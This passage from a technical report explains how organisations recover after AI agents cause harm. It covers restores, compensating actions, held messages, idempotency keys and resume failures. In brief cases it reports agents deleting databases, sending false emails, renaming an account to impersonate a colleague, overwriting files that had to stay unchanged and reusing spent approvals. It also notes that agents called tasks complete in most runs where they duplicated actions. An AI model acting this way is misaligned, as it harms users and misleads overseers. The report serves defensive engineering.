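| 12 Mill Lane | 12 Lane Mill | 12 Lane Mill | Put back the address from the backup |
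| 8 Park Road | 8 Road Park | 40 Hill Street | Keep the live address, because the customer has changed it |
| No record | No record | 5 Dock Street | Keep the live record, because the customer is new |

Without the middle version, staff can see that the live address differs from the backup, but they can't tell whether the agent or the customer changed it. The database log may contain that version, and a snapshot taken just after the agent finished would too. Hermes makes a similar comparison when it restores only files that still match what the agent last wrote.

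GitLab had to make some selective repairs even after its full restore. The staging copy lacked webhooks, which are automatic messages to other services, because GitLab removes them so that test systems don't send any by accident. Engineers loaded the original snapshot into a second database and copied the webhooks from there. They also raised the database's ID counters by 100,000. Otherwise, a new project could have received the same ID as one from the lost six hours, and an old link might have opened the wrong project. For some lost projects, GitLab could recreate a basic entry from the surviving Git repository, but without the issues and merge requests.

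Correcting a record doesn't correct what was already calculated from it. The retailer's delivery routes and regional sales figures for early November would still be based on the wrong addresses. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists a research system called REVISE that recomputes only the work a correction has invalidated. To do the same by hand, staff need to know which reports used the bad rows.

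A full restore is usually better when someone notices the damage within minutes and few people have used the system since. It is simpler and easier to rehearse. A selective restore takes more skill, and the comparison script can introduce errors, so staff should run the known queries again afterwards.

Restoring a single table is a common compromise. After the agent dropped the customer table at 15:00, the retailer could have loaded only that table from the 02:00 backup and kept the day's orders. Some of those orders would have come from people who registered after 02:00 and were missing from the restored table. The query for orders without a customer would list these orders, and staff could recreate the few missing customer records from the order confirmations.

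## Which harms does no backup reverse?

The retailer can restore its customer table, but customers still have the 300 emails saying their accounts were closed. Crash recovery researchers call this the output commit problem and have worked on it since at least 1985, when Robert Strom and Shaula Yemini wrote about it.

### The output commit problem

*A survey of rollback-recovery protocols in message-passing systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) gives two examples of actions that can't be rolled back. A printer can't take back a character it has printed, and a cash machine can't recover money it has dispensed.

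Suppose a bank's computer saves its state at noon, pays out $100 at 12:05 and crashes at 12:06. If it restarts from the noon state, it has no record of the withdrawal, so the customer has the cash and an unchanged balance. The usual remedy is to write each withdrawal to durable storage before the machine releases the money, which adds a short delay.

Messages between programs in the same system are easier to deal with, because the recovery software can roll back the receiver as well, which it cannot do to a customer, a bank or another company. If the retailer's agent had sent a false cancellation to the retailer's own warehouse program, staff could restore both programs to a moment before the message. Elnozahy and colleagues warn that such rollbacks can cascade, with each restored program forcing another one back, sometimes all the way to the start.

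The standard remedy also assumes that programs stop when they fail, as those covered by the survey do, so whatever they sent earlier was correct and the system only has to keep a record of it. But an agent can send something that was wrong from the start. The retailer could use a reliable log of the 300 emails to find out whom to contact, but the emails would still be false.

### Three classes of harm

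It helps to sort harms by what can be done about them afterwards:

- **Restorable state** lies inside the recovery boundary. The customer table is an example.
- **Compensable effects** lie outside it, but a new action can offset them, as a refund offsets a wrong charge. Such a compensating action leaves the original event in the record and often leaves some cost behind.
- **Irreversible effects** are ones that no later action offsets in any meaningful way, such as a stranger reading a customer's medical history.

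An effect can move from one class to another within minutes. An email waiting in the retailer's outbox is restorable state, because staff can still delete it. Once it reaches a customer, staff can only send a correction.

One mistake can also cause more than one class of harm. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that is supposed to email its user's boss but sends a sensitive message to the wrong person. The user can still email the boss, but that doesn't undo the disclosure.

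### Emails and posts

Features that appear to recall an email mostly work by delaying it. Gmail's Undo Send holds a message for 5 to 30 seconds, depending on the user's settings, so the user can cancel it. Microsoft's recall feature in Outlook can remove a message that has already arrived, but only from mailboxes in the sender's own organization. Neither would have helped the retailer, whose customers use their own mail providers. An agent that sends mail through an API may also skip the delay a person would get, much as API requests once skipped Railway's 48-hour grace period.

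The compensating action is a second email explaining the mistake. The retailer should take the recipient list from its mail log, because the customer table restored from 02:00 lacks anyone who registered later that day. Some customers will have opened an account elsewhere by the time they read the correction.

Users can delete social media posts and many chat messages. Patil and colleagues give deleting a Slack message as an example of an undo. This works if nobody has seen the message. If people have seen it, deletion limits how many more will, but screenshots and notification emails may survive. A retailer whose agent publicly announces a false price may therefore still face customers who expect to pay it, even after deleting the post.

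### Payments

Payment systems have procedures for reversing mistakes, with strict deadlines. In the United States, Regulation Z covers consumer credit cards and Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. Nacha, an industry body, sets the rules for ACH, the network that carries most US payroll and bill payments. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have adopted, covers wire transfers. The EU's second Payment Services Directive covers direct debits in euros.

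| Payment | Who can seek a reversal, and why | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US consumer credit card | The cardholder, for a billing error | Notice must reach the card issuer within 60 days after it sent the first statement showing the error |
| US consumer debit card or electronic transfer | The account holder, for an unauthorized or incorrect transfer | Notice must reach the bank within 60 days after it sent the first statement showing the transfer |
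| US ACH transfer | The sender, for a duplicate or for certain errors in the amount, recipient or date | The reversal must reach the recipient's bank within five banking days of settlement |
| US wire transfer | The sender, for any reason at first | Before the bank accepts the order; after that, generally only with the bank's agreement |
| Money sent abroad by a US consumer through a remittance provider | The sender, for any reason | 30 minutes after paying, if the recipient doesn't have the money yet |
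| Direct debit in euros | The payer | Eight weeks for an authorized debit, 13 months for an unauthorized one |
| Bitcoin | Nobody; the recipient can choose to send the money back | None |

Much of this protection is for consumers. A retailer whose agent pays from a business account in the US would rely mainly on the ACH and wire rules, although card networks also have their own dispute procedures.

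Whether a payment can be reversed depends as much on the reason as on the deadline. Under Regulation Z, billing errors include charges the cardholder didn't authorize and charges for goods that never arrived. If someone gives an agent a card and it buys the wrong laptop, the charge may well count as authorized. Under Regulation E, a transfer generally isn't unauthorized if the account holder gave the person who made it the means of access, but it is unclear how that applies when software makes the transfer. For a bad purchase, the shop's returns policy may be more useful than either regulation.

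Suppose the retailer's agent pays a supplier $12,000 by ACH instead of $1,200, and the payment settles on a Tuesday. If there are no bank holidays, the reversal has to reach the supplier's bank by the following Tuesday. Even then, the bank can return it unpaid if the supplier's account no longer holds enough money. After that, the retailer has to ask the supplier for the money or go to court.

Restoring the accounts database could make this worse. If staff restored Monday's version, the record of the payment would disappear, but the supplier would still have the money. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* that a restore can't undo a request an agent has already sent, so an agent resuming from the older state might pay twice.

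Cryptocurrency transfers are the hardest payments to recover. Once the Bitcoin network has confirmed a transfer, no bank or card issuer can reverse it. Companies that issue dollar-linked tokens can sometimes freeze the recipient's balance, but only before the recipient moves the money.

### Leaks, physical actions and lost time

If an agent publishes a retailer's payment key in a public code repository, deleting the file doesn't help much, because someone may have copied the key already. The retailer has to revoke the key and issue a new one, which stops further use but doesn't recover any money a thief has already moved with the old key.

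Leaks of personal data are worse because nobody can reissue a customer's date of birth or medical history. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company must generally notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The company may also have to tell the people affected, who can then watch for fraud. These steps reduce the harm but don't reverse the disclosure.

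Agents connected to equipment or logistics can cause physical effects. If the warehouse ships 40 parcels to scrambled addresses, the courier may be able to return most of them, at a cost. If an agent switches off a freezer overnight, switching it back on doesn't save the food.

A restore also can't reverse the losses from an outage. The retailer's shop was closed from 15:00 to 19:00, and some customers went elsewhere. A faster restore would only have shortened the closure. PocketOS got its database back after an agent deleted it, but by then its car rental customers had spent a Saturday rebuilding bookings by hand. Listing such a case as "fully recovered" is accurate for the data but omits the work the outage caused for customers.

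### Sagas and compensating actions

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a systematic way to use compensating actions in their 1987 paper *Sagas*. Long database jobs can keep other users waiting, so a saga splits such a job into smaller steps, T1, T2, T3 and so on, and pairs each with a compensating action, C1, C2, C3 and so on. If the job fails after T3, the system runs C3, C2 and C1, in that order, because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

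A compensating action differs from a restore when other people are using the same data. Suppose a flight has 40 free seats. An agent books one, leaving 39, and another customer books one, leaving 38. A compensating action cancels the agent's booking by adding one seat back, which correctly leaves 39. Restoring the database to its state before the agent's booking would also erase the other customer's booking and incorrectly show 40 free seats.

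*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis et al., 2026) uses a holiday booking to show where sagas fall short. The flight is refundable, but the hotel charges a cancellation fee and the confirmation email cannot be unsent. The same problem could arise if an agent booked a business trip for the wrong week and the traveler noticed an hour later.

| Step | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Book a flight for $420 | Cancel it and get $420 back | Nothing, once the refund arrives |
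| Book a hotel for $300 | Cancel it and get $250 back | A $50 fee |
| Email the host with the arrival date | Send a correction | The host has read the first email and moved a meeting |

The saga works as designed, but the traveler still loses $50 and has an annoyed host. Restoring the travel app's database would have been worse than doing nothing, because the bookings would vanish from the app while the airline and the hotel still expected the traveler.

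Compensating actions can also fail. If the hotel's website is down, the trip stays half canceled until someone tries again. Or the agent may lack permission, since a login that can charge a card can't necessarily issue refunds. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) addresses the permission problem by making compensation part of the policy that allows the action, so a rule that lets an agent make a booking also authorizes its cancellation if the conditions for the booking no longer hold. According to the same paper, compensation is hard when several agents act at once, because canceling one agent's step may disturb another's.

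### Undo actions in GoEX and Planarian

Patil and colleagues brought these ideas to language-model agents in 2024 with GoEX, a program that runs an agent's actions for it. They argue that people often find it easier to judge a result than to check a plan or code, so GoEX lets the agent act, shows the user what happened and offers an undo. They concede that checking the process may be better for something like an audit report.

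Each action needs a matching undo action. A developer can supply these pairs in advance, or the language model can write the undo command itself. GoEX keeps a table of which reversals worked, so that the model is wrong "at most once" about each one. One mistake is tolerable with a calendar entry but could be very expensive with a bank transfer. The undo command also needs the right details. For example, undoing a Slack message means deleting that particular message, and a delete command with the wrong count could remove others.

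GoEX lets the user choose between two ways to undo database changes. The model can write a reverse command, which GoEX first tests on a small imitation of the database that the model also creates. Or GoEX can keep the transaction open until the user approves or cancels it. The database itself guarantees the second method, but other users may have to wait until the transaction closes.

Some actions can't be undone, so GoEX limits what the agent can access. A user might let an agent read email but not send it, or let it order a pizza, accepting that it may go to the wrong address, but not access a bank account. The prototype enforces these limits crudely, by checking whether the user's request contains the service's name, so a request that mentions the bank in passing would presumably unlock the bank's credentials. Patil and colleagues present GoEX as a first step and don't report how often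 its undo actions succeed.

Later systems rely less on the model's judgment during recovery. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) argues that a model planning its own recovery can be slow and costly, compensate for actions that didn't need it, and leave some effects in place because of hallucinations. RAC logs the agent's actions and has ordinary software run the compensating ones. Developers describe each pair of action and compensating action through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, so that different agent frameworks can find them.

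Planarian takes snapshots between an agent's tool calls, and it can also compensate for changes that restoring a snapshot doesn't undo. Guo and colleagues give the example of an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. Restoring only the local files would remove the report but leave the database changed, so Planarian also undoes the changes to the database.

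Planarian saves the old rows in the same database transaction as each change, so a deletion can't happen without the copy needed to undo it. This made database requests take 1.3 times as long but hardly affected the total time, most of which the agent spends waiting for the model. After a rollback, the agent keeps its memory of the failed attempt, which should help it avoid repeating the error.

Planarian rejects anything it can't undo, so an agent whose tools all went through such a system couldn't send the 300 emails. That is safe, but it rules out a lot of useful work.

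### Holding an effect before release

A less drastic approach is to let the agent request an email but hold it until the rest of the task has succeeded. If the retailer had held its agent's emails for half an hour and someone had canceled them at 15:10, no customer would have received one. Because the hold acts before any harm occurs, it is prevention and belongs on the left of a bow-tie diagram, with the approval rules. Backups belong on the right, and a company shouldn't credit them with stopping emails that the hold stopped.

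Atomix sorts an agent's actions by how they can be undone:

1. Reversible actions, such as booking a refundable flight, run at once. If the task fails, Atomix runs their compensating actions in reverse order.
2. Actions that can easily wait, such as writing a local file, run only when the task succeeds.
3. Irreversible actions, such as emails and money transfers, also wait. The agent receives a reply saying that the action is in a queue.

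When the agent has finished all the steps of a task, Atomix closes the list of steps to additions. It releases the email only after checking that no earlier, conflicting work on the same booking or record is still to come. In the travel example, if the flight booking failed, Atomix would cancel the hotel and discard the confirmation email before anyone could read it.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with tasks that sent messages to a real receiver. They made the tasks fail in five ways, including a tool error, a timeout and a veto just before the end, and ran 100 trials of each. The message should not have gone out in any of the 500 trials.

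| Method | Wrong messages sent, out of 500 |
|---|---:|
| No safeguard | 500 |
| Saga: send first, compensate later | 400 |
| Restore a checkpoint and repeat the steps | 200 |
| Atomix, with the message in the wrong class | 300 |
| Atomix | 0 |

Every method also delivered all 500 messages in a second set of trials where sending was correct, so Atomix didn't prevent leaks by blocking everything. With 500 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its leak rate still extends to 0.74%. Two older techniques also leaked nothing once the researchers had adapted them to the email tool, so the result is good evidence for holding messages in general. Atomix's advantage was that it needed only 17 lines of code per tool, compared with 30 and 50 for the other two.

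A different experiment shows how well restoring works when no action is irreversible. On τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks, the researchers made 30% of tool calls fail. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly, and restoring a checkpoint and repeating the steps completed 16. The two methods recovered from faults about equally well, but the checkpoint method had leaked 200 messages.

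Atomix depends on developers putting each action in the right class, as the 300 leaked messages show. When a task includes several irreversible actions, Atomix releases them one after another, so a payment might go through and the email about it might then fail. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that software in Atomix's position can't prevent this unless the outside services cooperate.

Atomix also doesn't check whether a message is correct. It checks whether the task has succeeded, and the retailer's agent could have completed its task while telling 300 customers something false. Developers can write their own check to run before release.

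*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose main purpose is to check what an agent is about to do. The system makes the agent's file changes in a private copy of the workspace, called shadow state, and holds outgoing messages in an "effect outbox". It also tracks which earlier information each new piece came from. When the task is complete, the system examines everything together and either applies the changes and releases the messages or discards them all.

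The main example in the Cordon paper is an agent investigating an outage. The agent reads logs that happen to contain a secret key, summarizes them and prepares a Slack message for the team. Each step looks normal on its own. Cordon can detect that the message derives from a file containing a secret, even if the summary no longer includes the exact key, and can stop the message before anyone reads it.

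The researchers ran 45 tasks that each involved a risky action, such as leaking a secret or deleting a large number of files. Without protection, the agent carried out the risky action in all 45. Checks modeled on existing defenses stopped 14, detected 5 too late and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers built the tasks around five kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address, so its perfect score doesn't mean it would stop every risky action in ordinary use.

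Cordon interfered little with normal work. Agents solved 90% of a set of harmless τ-bench tasks with it and 87.5% without it, a difference the researchers attributed to chance. On the risky tasks, the average time rose from about 26 seconds to 31 when a reviewer approved every request. The reviewer still has to notice the harmful requests, and may not read carefully after approving 45 in a row.

In 15 trials, Chen and colleagues also compared how well Cordon and Git clean up after a failed step. `git restore` and `git reset` typically left 73 differences in the files, and the task couldn't continue properly in any trial. Adding `git clean` let it continue in 12. The other three involved changed file permissions, which Git didn't put back. Cordon left no differences and passed all 15 trials, because it only had to discard its private copy.

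Holding a message in a queue is impractical when the agent needs a reply before it can continue, as when it asks a supplier for a quote. Developers then have to release the message early or split the task in two. Cordon and Atomix also control only the actions that pass through them, so an agent with another route to the mail server can still send messages.

### How many agent systems can roll back

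*Always-On Agents* covers 435 works, of which 27 (about 6%) have some form of rollback. By comparison, 269 deal with retrieving stored information, 127 with updating it and 66 with forgetting it. The survey doesn't claim to cover the whole field, and it counts research papers and benchmarks as well as working systems, so 6% isn't the share of commercial agents with an undo feature.

The 27 also combine three kinds of rollback:

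- **Internal-state rollback** returns the agent's own stored facts to an earlier version.
- **Workflow rollback** compensates for the completed steps of an unfinished task, as a saga does.
- **External-effect rollback** undoes something that has already taken effect elsewhere, such as a payment.

The survey considers the total almost certainly too high for external effects, the kind that matters most after a wrong payment.

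Rolling back an agent's internal state may achieve little. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives the example of an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would have ended the waiting, but the account would have kept its new name and the wrong colleague would still have had the message.

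In the same study, a language model judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of 95 failed runs. External effects explain few of the other failures, since most of the tasks involved answering questions. In 56 runs, the model attributed the failure to a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again after a restore. It rated its own confidence as medium in more than half of the records.

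Product descriptions often use the word "rollback" for all of this. Before relying on the feature, a buyer could ask the vendor to roll back a task that changes a file, charges a test card and sends an email, and then check the file, card statement and inbox.

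## What can go wrong when an agent resumes from a restored state?

After a rollback, an agent has no memory of the payments and messages it has sent since the restore point, so it may send them again. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, describe how this can happen when a user asks an agent to send $500 to someone called Bob:

1. The framework, which is the software that runs the agent step by step, saves a checkpoint.
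2. The agent makes up a random reference number and sends it to the bank with a transfer request. The bank pays Bob $500.
3. The agent asks another service to confirm the receipt. The service sends back a garbled reply, and the agent crashes.
4. The framework restores the checkpoint. The agent knows that it should pay Bob but not that it already has.
5. The agent makes up a new reference number and sends the request again. The bank has never seen this number, so it pays Bob another $500.

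The bank's records show two ordinary transfers with different references. Nobody may notice the mistake until someone compares the payments with the invoices.

### Idempotency keys

The reference number is an idempotency key, an identifier that a client sends with a request so that the server can recognize a repeat. The server stores each key with the result of its request. If the same key arrives again, the server returns the stored result and does nothing else. According to *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), the payment company Stripe also rejects a repeated key if the request's details, such as the amount, have changed.

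When a request times out, the client can't tell whether the request or the reply got lost. An idempotency key lets the client safely send the request again.

This works only if the client sends the same key both times. An ordinary program can save the key before sending the request. In the transfer to Bob, the agent generated the key after the checkpoint, so the restore erased it.

Calculating the key from the request doesn't fully solve this, because a language model writes each request from scratch. Zheng and colleagues point out that tiny rounding differences in the hardware can make a model produce different text from the same input, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. If the payment note reads "Payment to Bob" the first time and "Bob, invoice 118" the second, a key calculated from the whole request will change too.

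*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes software that calculates the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and the approximate time. This is better than letting the model choose a key, but a reworded note or a late restart would still change it. A key based only on facts that identify the payment, such as the invoice number, would be safer.

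### Ten restores and ten duplicate payments

Zheng and colleagues tested the transfer using Claude Code with Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, and a simulated bank that recognized repeated reference numbers. The agent paid twice in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one, so the restore caused the duplicate payments.

All ten trials produced a duplicate payment, so the true rate in this set-up is at least 74%, with 95% confidence. But the researchers placed each checkpoint just before the payment, and in ordinary use many restores won't go back past a payment. The test also covered only one model, one agent tool and one simulated bank.

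Similar problems occur outside the laboratory. The researchers found user reports of repeated actions or other side effects for all 12 agent frameworks they examined. Users of CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents, reported that it re-sent emails, and users of the automation tool n8n reported repeated charges after retries. How often this happens can't be determined from such reports.

ACRFence is the researchers' proposed fix. It would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible call. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new call with the log and choose one of three responses:

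- If the call has the same purpose as an earlier one, ACRFence returns the recorded reply and sends nothing.
- If the call differs in a way that matters, such as a new recipient, ACRFence blocks it and shows the agent the earlier call. The agent can continue only by explicitly starting a separate branch.
- If the call reuses a spent credential, ACRFence warns the agent first.

Zheng and colleagues did not implement ACRFence, so nobody knows how well it would work. They acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call. For example, two separate $500 invoices from Bob would look a lot like one payment sent twice.

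### Frameworks that repeat finished work

Some frameworks repeat actions when they resume, even when no language model is involved. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested five frameworks with fixed scripts and found that resuming means different things in different frameworks.

CrewAI's documentation says a restored run won't repeat completed work, but in the tests it did. LlamaIndex Workflows warns developers that it may replay the start of a step and tells them to make that work safe to repeat. LangGraph, a widely used framework, didn't repeat completed work after a pause for human input but did after a crash. A fourth framework, pydantic-graph, couldn't resume at all after a crash during a step. A developer who moves a payment workflow from one framework to another could therefore start making duplicate payments without seeing an error message.

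A resumed agent can also mishandle human approvals. Khan had several processes resume the same paused approval at once, and in 36 of 40 test configurations every process carried out the approved action. In another test, Khan returned to an approval step in LangGraph and gave a different answer. LangGraph stored the new answer but continued with the old one, so an action might still go ahead after a user goes back and changes "approve" to "reject".

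Khan proves that if an accidental repeat and a deliberate new attempt look identical, a framework can't always handle both correctly. It has to treat identical messages the same way, so it will either repeat an action by accident or ignore a genuine request. The remedy is to include a marker in the message that distinguishes the two.

### Five kinds of resume failure

Duplicate actions are only one way that resuming can fail. *Safe to Resume?* defines five types of failure and reports tests for them on five systems: LangGraph, CrewAI, Hermes, Cline and E2B. Each system ran 347 tasks, for a total of 1,735 runs. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench and AgentBench, which includes database work and a simulated household. After each run, the researchers restored a randomly chosen checkpoint and repeated the relevant steps.

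| Failure | Example | Runs affected |
|---|---|---:|
| The checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs | The agent remembers checking a settings file, but the restart has rebuilt the file from an unchecked template | 1,166 (67.2%) |
| Parts of the restored state come from different moments | The agent remembers that the tests passed, but the code dates from before the fix | 489 (28.2%) |
| The outside world has changed since the checkpoint | The restored mailing list includes someone who has left the company | 198 (11.4%) |
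| Repeating a step gives a different result | A random selection of tests finds a fault the first time and misses it the second | 1,174 (67.7%) |
| The restore erases the record of an external effect | The agent creates an access key, forgets it and creates another, while the first stays active | 40 (2.3%) |

One run can appear in several rows. The researchers counted a failure when the mismatch involved something that could change the task's outcome, so the table doesn't mean that two thirds of restored runs ended badly. They checked the automated results by hand and found few errors, although the software missed about a tenth of the failures in the last row.

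All 489 cases of mismatched moments came from Hermes and Cline, which can restore a project's files without returning the whole conversation to the same point. The agent then works from a conversation that no longer matches the files. Cline users can reduce this risk by restoring the files and conversation together. E2B had no failures of the first two types because it saves a sandbox's files and memory in one snapshot.

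Vague wording also causes problems after a restore. The researchers found 1,357 phrases in the agents' saved state whose meaning depended on outside conditions, including 222 uses of "now" and 178 of "current state". A restored agent that reads "the price is correct now" may apply a week-old judgment to today's price. Recording the date and the version of the price list would avoid this mistake.

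The 2.3% figure for external effects is low mainly because few of the tasks had any. Most involved local files, databases or simulated environments, where there was no payment to repeat, so 2.3% is not a good estimate of the failure rate for an agent that pays suppliers all day.

### Acting first or saving first

The same researchers then built 96 workflows that did have external effects: 30 payments, 31 messages and 35 changes to resources such as cloud servers. They wanted to know whether an agent should save a checkpoint before or after it acts. In each workflow, they caused a failure between the action and the save, then resumed from the latest checkpoint.

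If an agent crashes between taking an action, such as making a payment, and saving a checkpoint, it can make a mistake when it resumes, whichever step came first. When the agent acted first, 90 of the 96 workflows went wrong because the checkpoint didn't show the completed payment, so the agent could pay again. When it saved first, 93 went wrong because the checkpoint recorded a payment that the agent had never made, and the agent skipped it. These rates apply only to crashes between the two steps, and that gap may be very short.

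If a developer has to choose, the better order depends on the action. A missed payment is more likely to be noticed than a double payment, because the supplier usually sends a reminder, while a recipient who is paid twice may say nothing. For a safety alert, sending a duplicate is much better than sending none.

A durable record of effects can close the gap if it works together with an idempotency key. For the transfer to Bob, the steps could be:

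1. Before contacting the bank, ordinary software writes a log entry: pay Bob $500 for invoice 118, with this key, status "started".
2. The software sends the request with that key.
3. When the bank confirms the payment, the software changes the status to "done" and stores the confirmation.
4. After a restore, the software reads the log before the agent does anything. If the entry says "done", it gives the agent the stored confirmation. If it says "started", it sends the request again with the same key.

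If the crash comes after step 1, the bank receives the request for the first time in step 4. If it comes after step 2, the bank recognizes the key and doesn't pay again. Either way, Bob gets $500 once. The log must be stored where the restore won't change it. If the retailer kept it in the database that staff restore from the nightly backup, the restore would erase the log entries too.

A key can't catch every conflict. In a follow-up paper, Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that is buying one laptop for a school. It saves a checkpoint, gets approval for the purchase and authorizes payment to one supplier. It then restores the checkpoint to compare a second supplier. If it pays the second supplier too, the school buys two laptops, because the payments are different requests with different keys.

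To prevent this, the framework needs a record that the agent can't edit, showing which calls belong to the same purchase. The text of a call isn't enough, because a restored request to approve a purchase might repeat an earlier request or start a new purchase. The follow-up paper gives an algorithm that uses such a record and the school's purchasing rules to find every safe way to continue, or prove that there isn't one. The researchers checked its core with the proof checker Lean. The algorithm still relies on someone writing down the rules and on every tool call going through the framework.

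### Asking the outside service first

Many services don't accept idempotency keys. With these services, the agent can check whether its first request took effect before it sends another, which is called reconciliation. Li tested how well this works in 25,930 simulated runs with nine models, in which requests to services such as billing and email timed out or failed in other ways. These runs didn't involve restores, but a restored agent also has to determine whether its earlier request went through.

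Checking worked well when the request had succeeded and only the reply was lost. The six strongest models created a duplicate in 0.5% of those runs. When the original request was still on its way, the same models created a duplicate in 56% of runs, because they checked, found nothing and sent the request again, and then both requests took effect.

Li proves that checking alone can't solve this problem unless the agent knows the longest time a request can take. When every delayed request took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking gave the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even an hour's wait gave the right result in only 84%.

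An unreliable way to check whether an action already happened can be worse than none. The strongest models duplicated about 30% of actions that they could look up but that had no key, compared with 13% of actions that they couldn't look up at all. When they couldn't check, they usually asked a human.

Idempotency keys were much more effective. When Li changed the simulated services so that every such action accepted a key, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4% across four models. The agents reused the original key in 432 retries of delayed requests, and none produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had left out the key at first or changed it for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1".

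Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) found in *RetryBench* that small changes in wording can affect whether a model uses the right key. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an invalid one. The model chose the valid key in 10 of 40 decisions when they labelled the invalid key "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when they labelled it "Alternative key string". Two other GPT-5.6 models made no mistakes under either label. It seems sensible to have ordinary software attach the keys, so that the result doesn't depend on the model or the wording.

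Liu and colleagues consider a retry justified in two situations. Either the service guarantees that a request repeated with the same key won't take effect twice, or there is proof that the first attempt ended without doing anything and can't take effect later. The guarantee usually expires. In their tests the service kept keys for 24 hours, so a key from Friday's payment would not stop an agent restored on Monday from paying again. Someone would then need to check the bank statement to see whether the first payment went through.

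Agents' own reports are little help in finding duplicates. In Li's tests, agents described the task as completed in 90% of the runs where they had duplicated something. A restored agent may not even know there was an earlier attempt, so something outside its memory, such as the effect log, has to prompt it to check for one.

### Spent approvals and revoked credentials

Restoring an agent can also give it back a permission it has already used. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data by giving the agent a single-use token. The agent deletes the data, and someone then restores the agent to its state just after the approval. The agent has the token again and doesn't remember using it, so it might use the token to delete another customer's data.

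Whether this works depends on the service that receives the token. In both of Zheng and colleagues' attempts with a service that checked only the token's signature, the service accepted the token again. A service that kept its own list of used tokens rejected the reused tokens. This list has to be kept outside the restored state, for the same reason as the effect log.

Restoring the service that issues credentials can also bring back old credentials. Zheng and colleagues cite a report about HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys, in which a single-use token reappeared after a restore and nobody could revoke it. If the retailer revokes an agent's key at 15:10 and then restores its user database from 02:00, the key may become valid again. Staff should keep a separate list of revoked keys and revoke them again before the agent resumes.

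### Choosing where to resume

Frameworks often resume from the newest checkpoint, which isn't always the right one. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) treats this choice as a separate problem from saving and restoring. Someone has to decide which saved state is fit to use, what the agent may do from there, and whether it should continue at all.

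One test compared two ways of choosing which version to restore, using 20 pairs of short documents. In each pair, version A had passed its check and the newer version B had failed. A file-writing tool then timed out, and the system had to recover. One method restored the newest version, B, all 20 times, while the other restored the newest approved version, A, all 20 times. A language model then repaired the documents, and all 40 passed the final check.

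The perfect scores are unsurprising, because the researchers supplied the rules and built the cases to separate the two methods. The final check didn't reveal the bad choice, which is a more useful finding. The check looked for one required detail in each document, such as a citation. A longer document might contain other errors from the rejected version that nobody thought to test for.

Restarting from the beginning avoids a bad checkpoint, but it repeats steps that had already succeeded. In scripted tasks that failed at the eighth and last step, restarting took 16 actions in total, and restoring the previous step took nine.

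Sometimes an agent should stop instead of resuming. Zhang and Liu tested cases where the approval had expired and cases where it was unclear whether an earlier outside action had taken effect. Their controller correctly refused to continue in all 24 of these runs and allowed the agent to continue in all 12 runs where it should. An evaluation needs both kinds of case because a system that always stopped would never repeat a payment, but it would also never finish a task.

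### When the plan was the problem

Restoring an agent's state doesn't help if the agent then follows the same bad plan. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* covers 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. A bad plan was the problem in 56 of those runs, while a restore would have been enough in 35. In 10 runs, the error began when a managing agent gave its team a garbled or wrong version of the task. Restoring the team to any later point would bring back the same faulty task.

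In the typical run, the first error came 18% of the way through, long before anyone could see its effects. Someone choosing a restore point based on when the effects appeared would therefore tend to pick one that already contained the error.

In 68 runs, the agent had evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. When an agent did try to recover, it usually changed its next action but kept the mistaken belief, and no recovery attempt completely removed the error.

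Claude, a language model, labelled the runs, and the researchers had no human labels made under the same protocol to compare with. For 88 runs, they compared the step where Claude said the error began with the step that people had earlier labelled as the decisive mistake. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of those runs. Some disagreement is normal because the labels mark slightly different things. Whether a restore would have been enough is also a judgment, since nobody reran the agents to test it.

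### AgentRewind

An agent that remembers why its last attempt failed is less likely to repeat the mistake. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that restores an earlier state and adds a note about the failed attempt.

1. Each time the model is about to make a decision, AgentRewind saves the conversation and the project files together.
2. If the agent judges that it is stuck, it can ask to rewind. It sees a list of checkpoints with a summary of what happened after each one.
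3. The agent picks a checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned, such as which ideas failed and what to try next.
4. AgentRewind restores the conversation and the files to that checkpoint, and adds the new note and any earlier ones to the conversation.

The researchers tested it on MettleBench, 82 engineering tasks that they adapted from existing benchmarks. Each task has between 5 and 12 requirements, and after each submission the agent learns only the first requirement it hasn't met. In one task, the agent had to repair software for astronomy images and then catalog a set of test files. Six of the files were broken on purpose and had to stay unchanged, but the agent ran the catalog program with the wrong setting and overwrote them.

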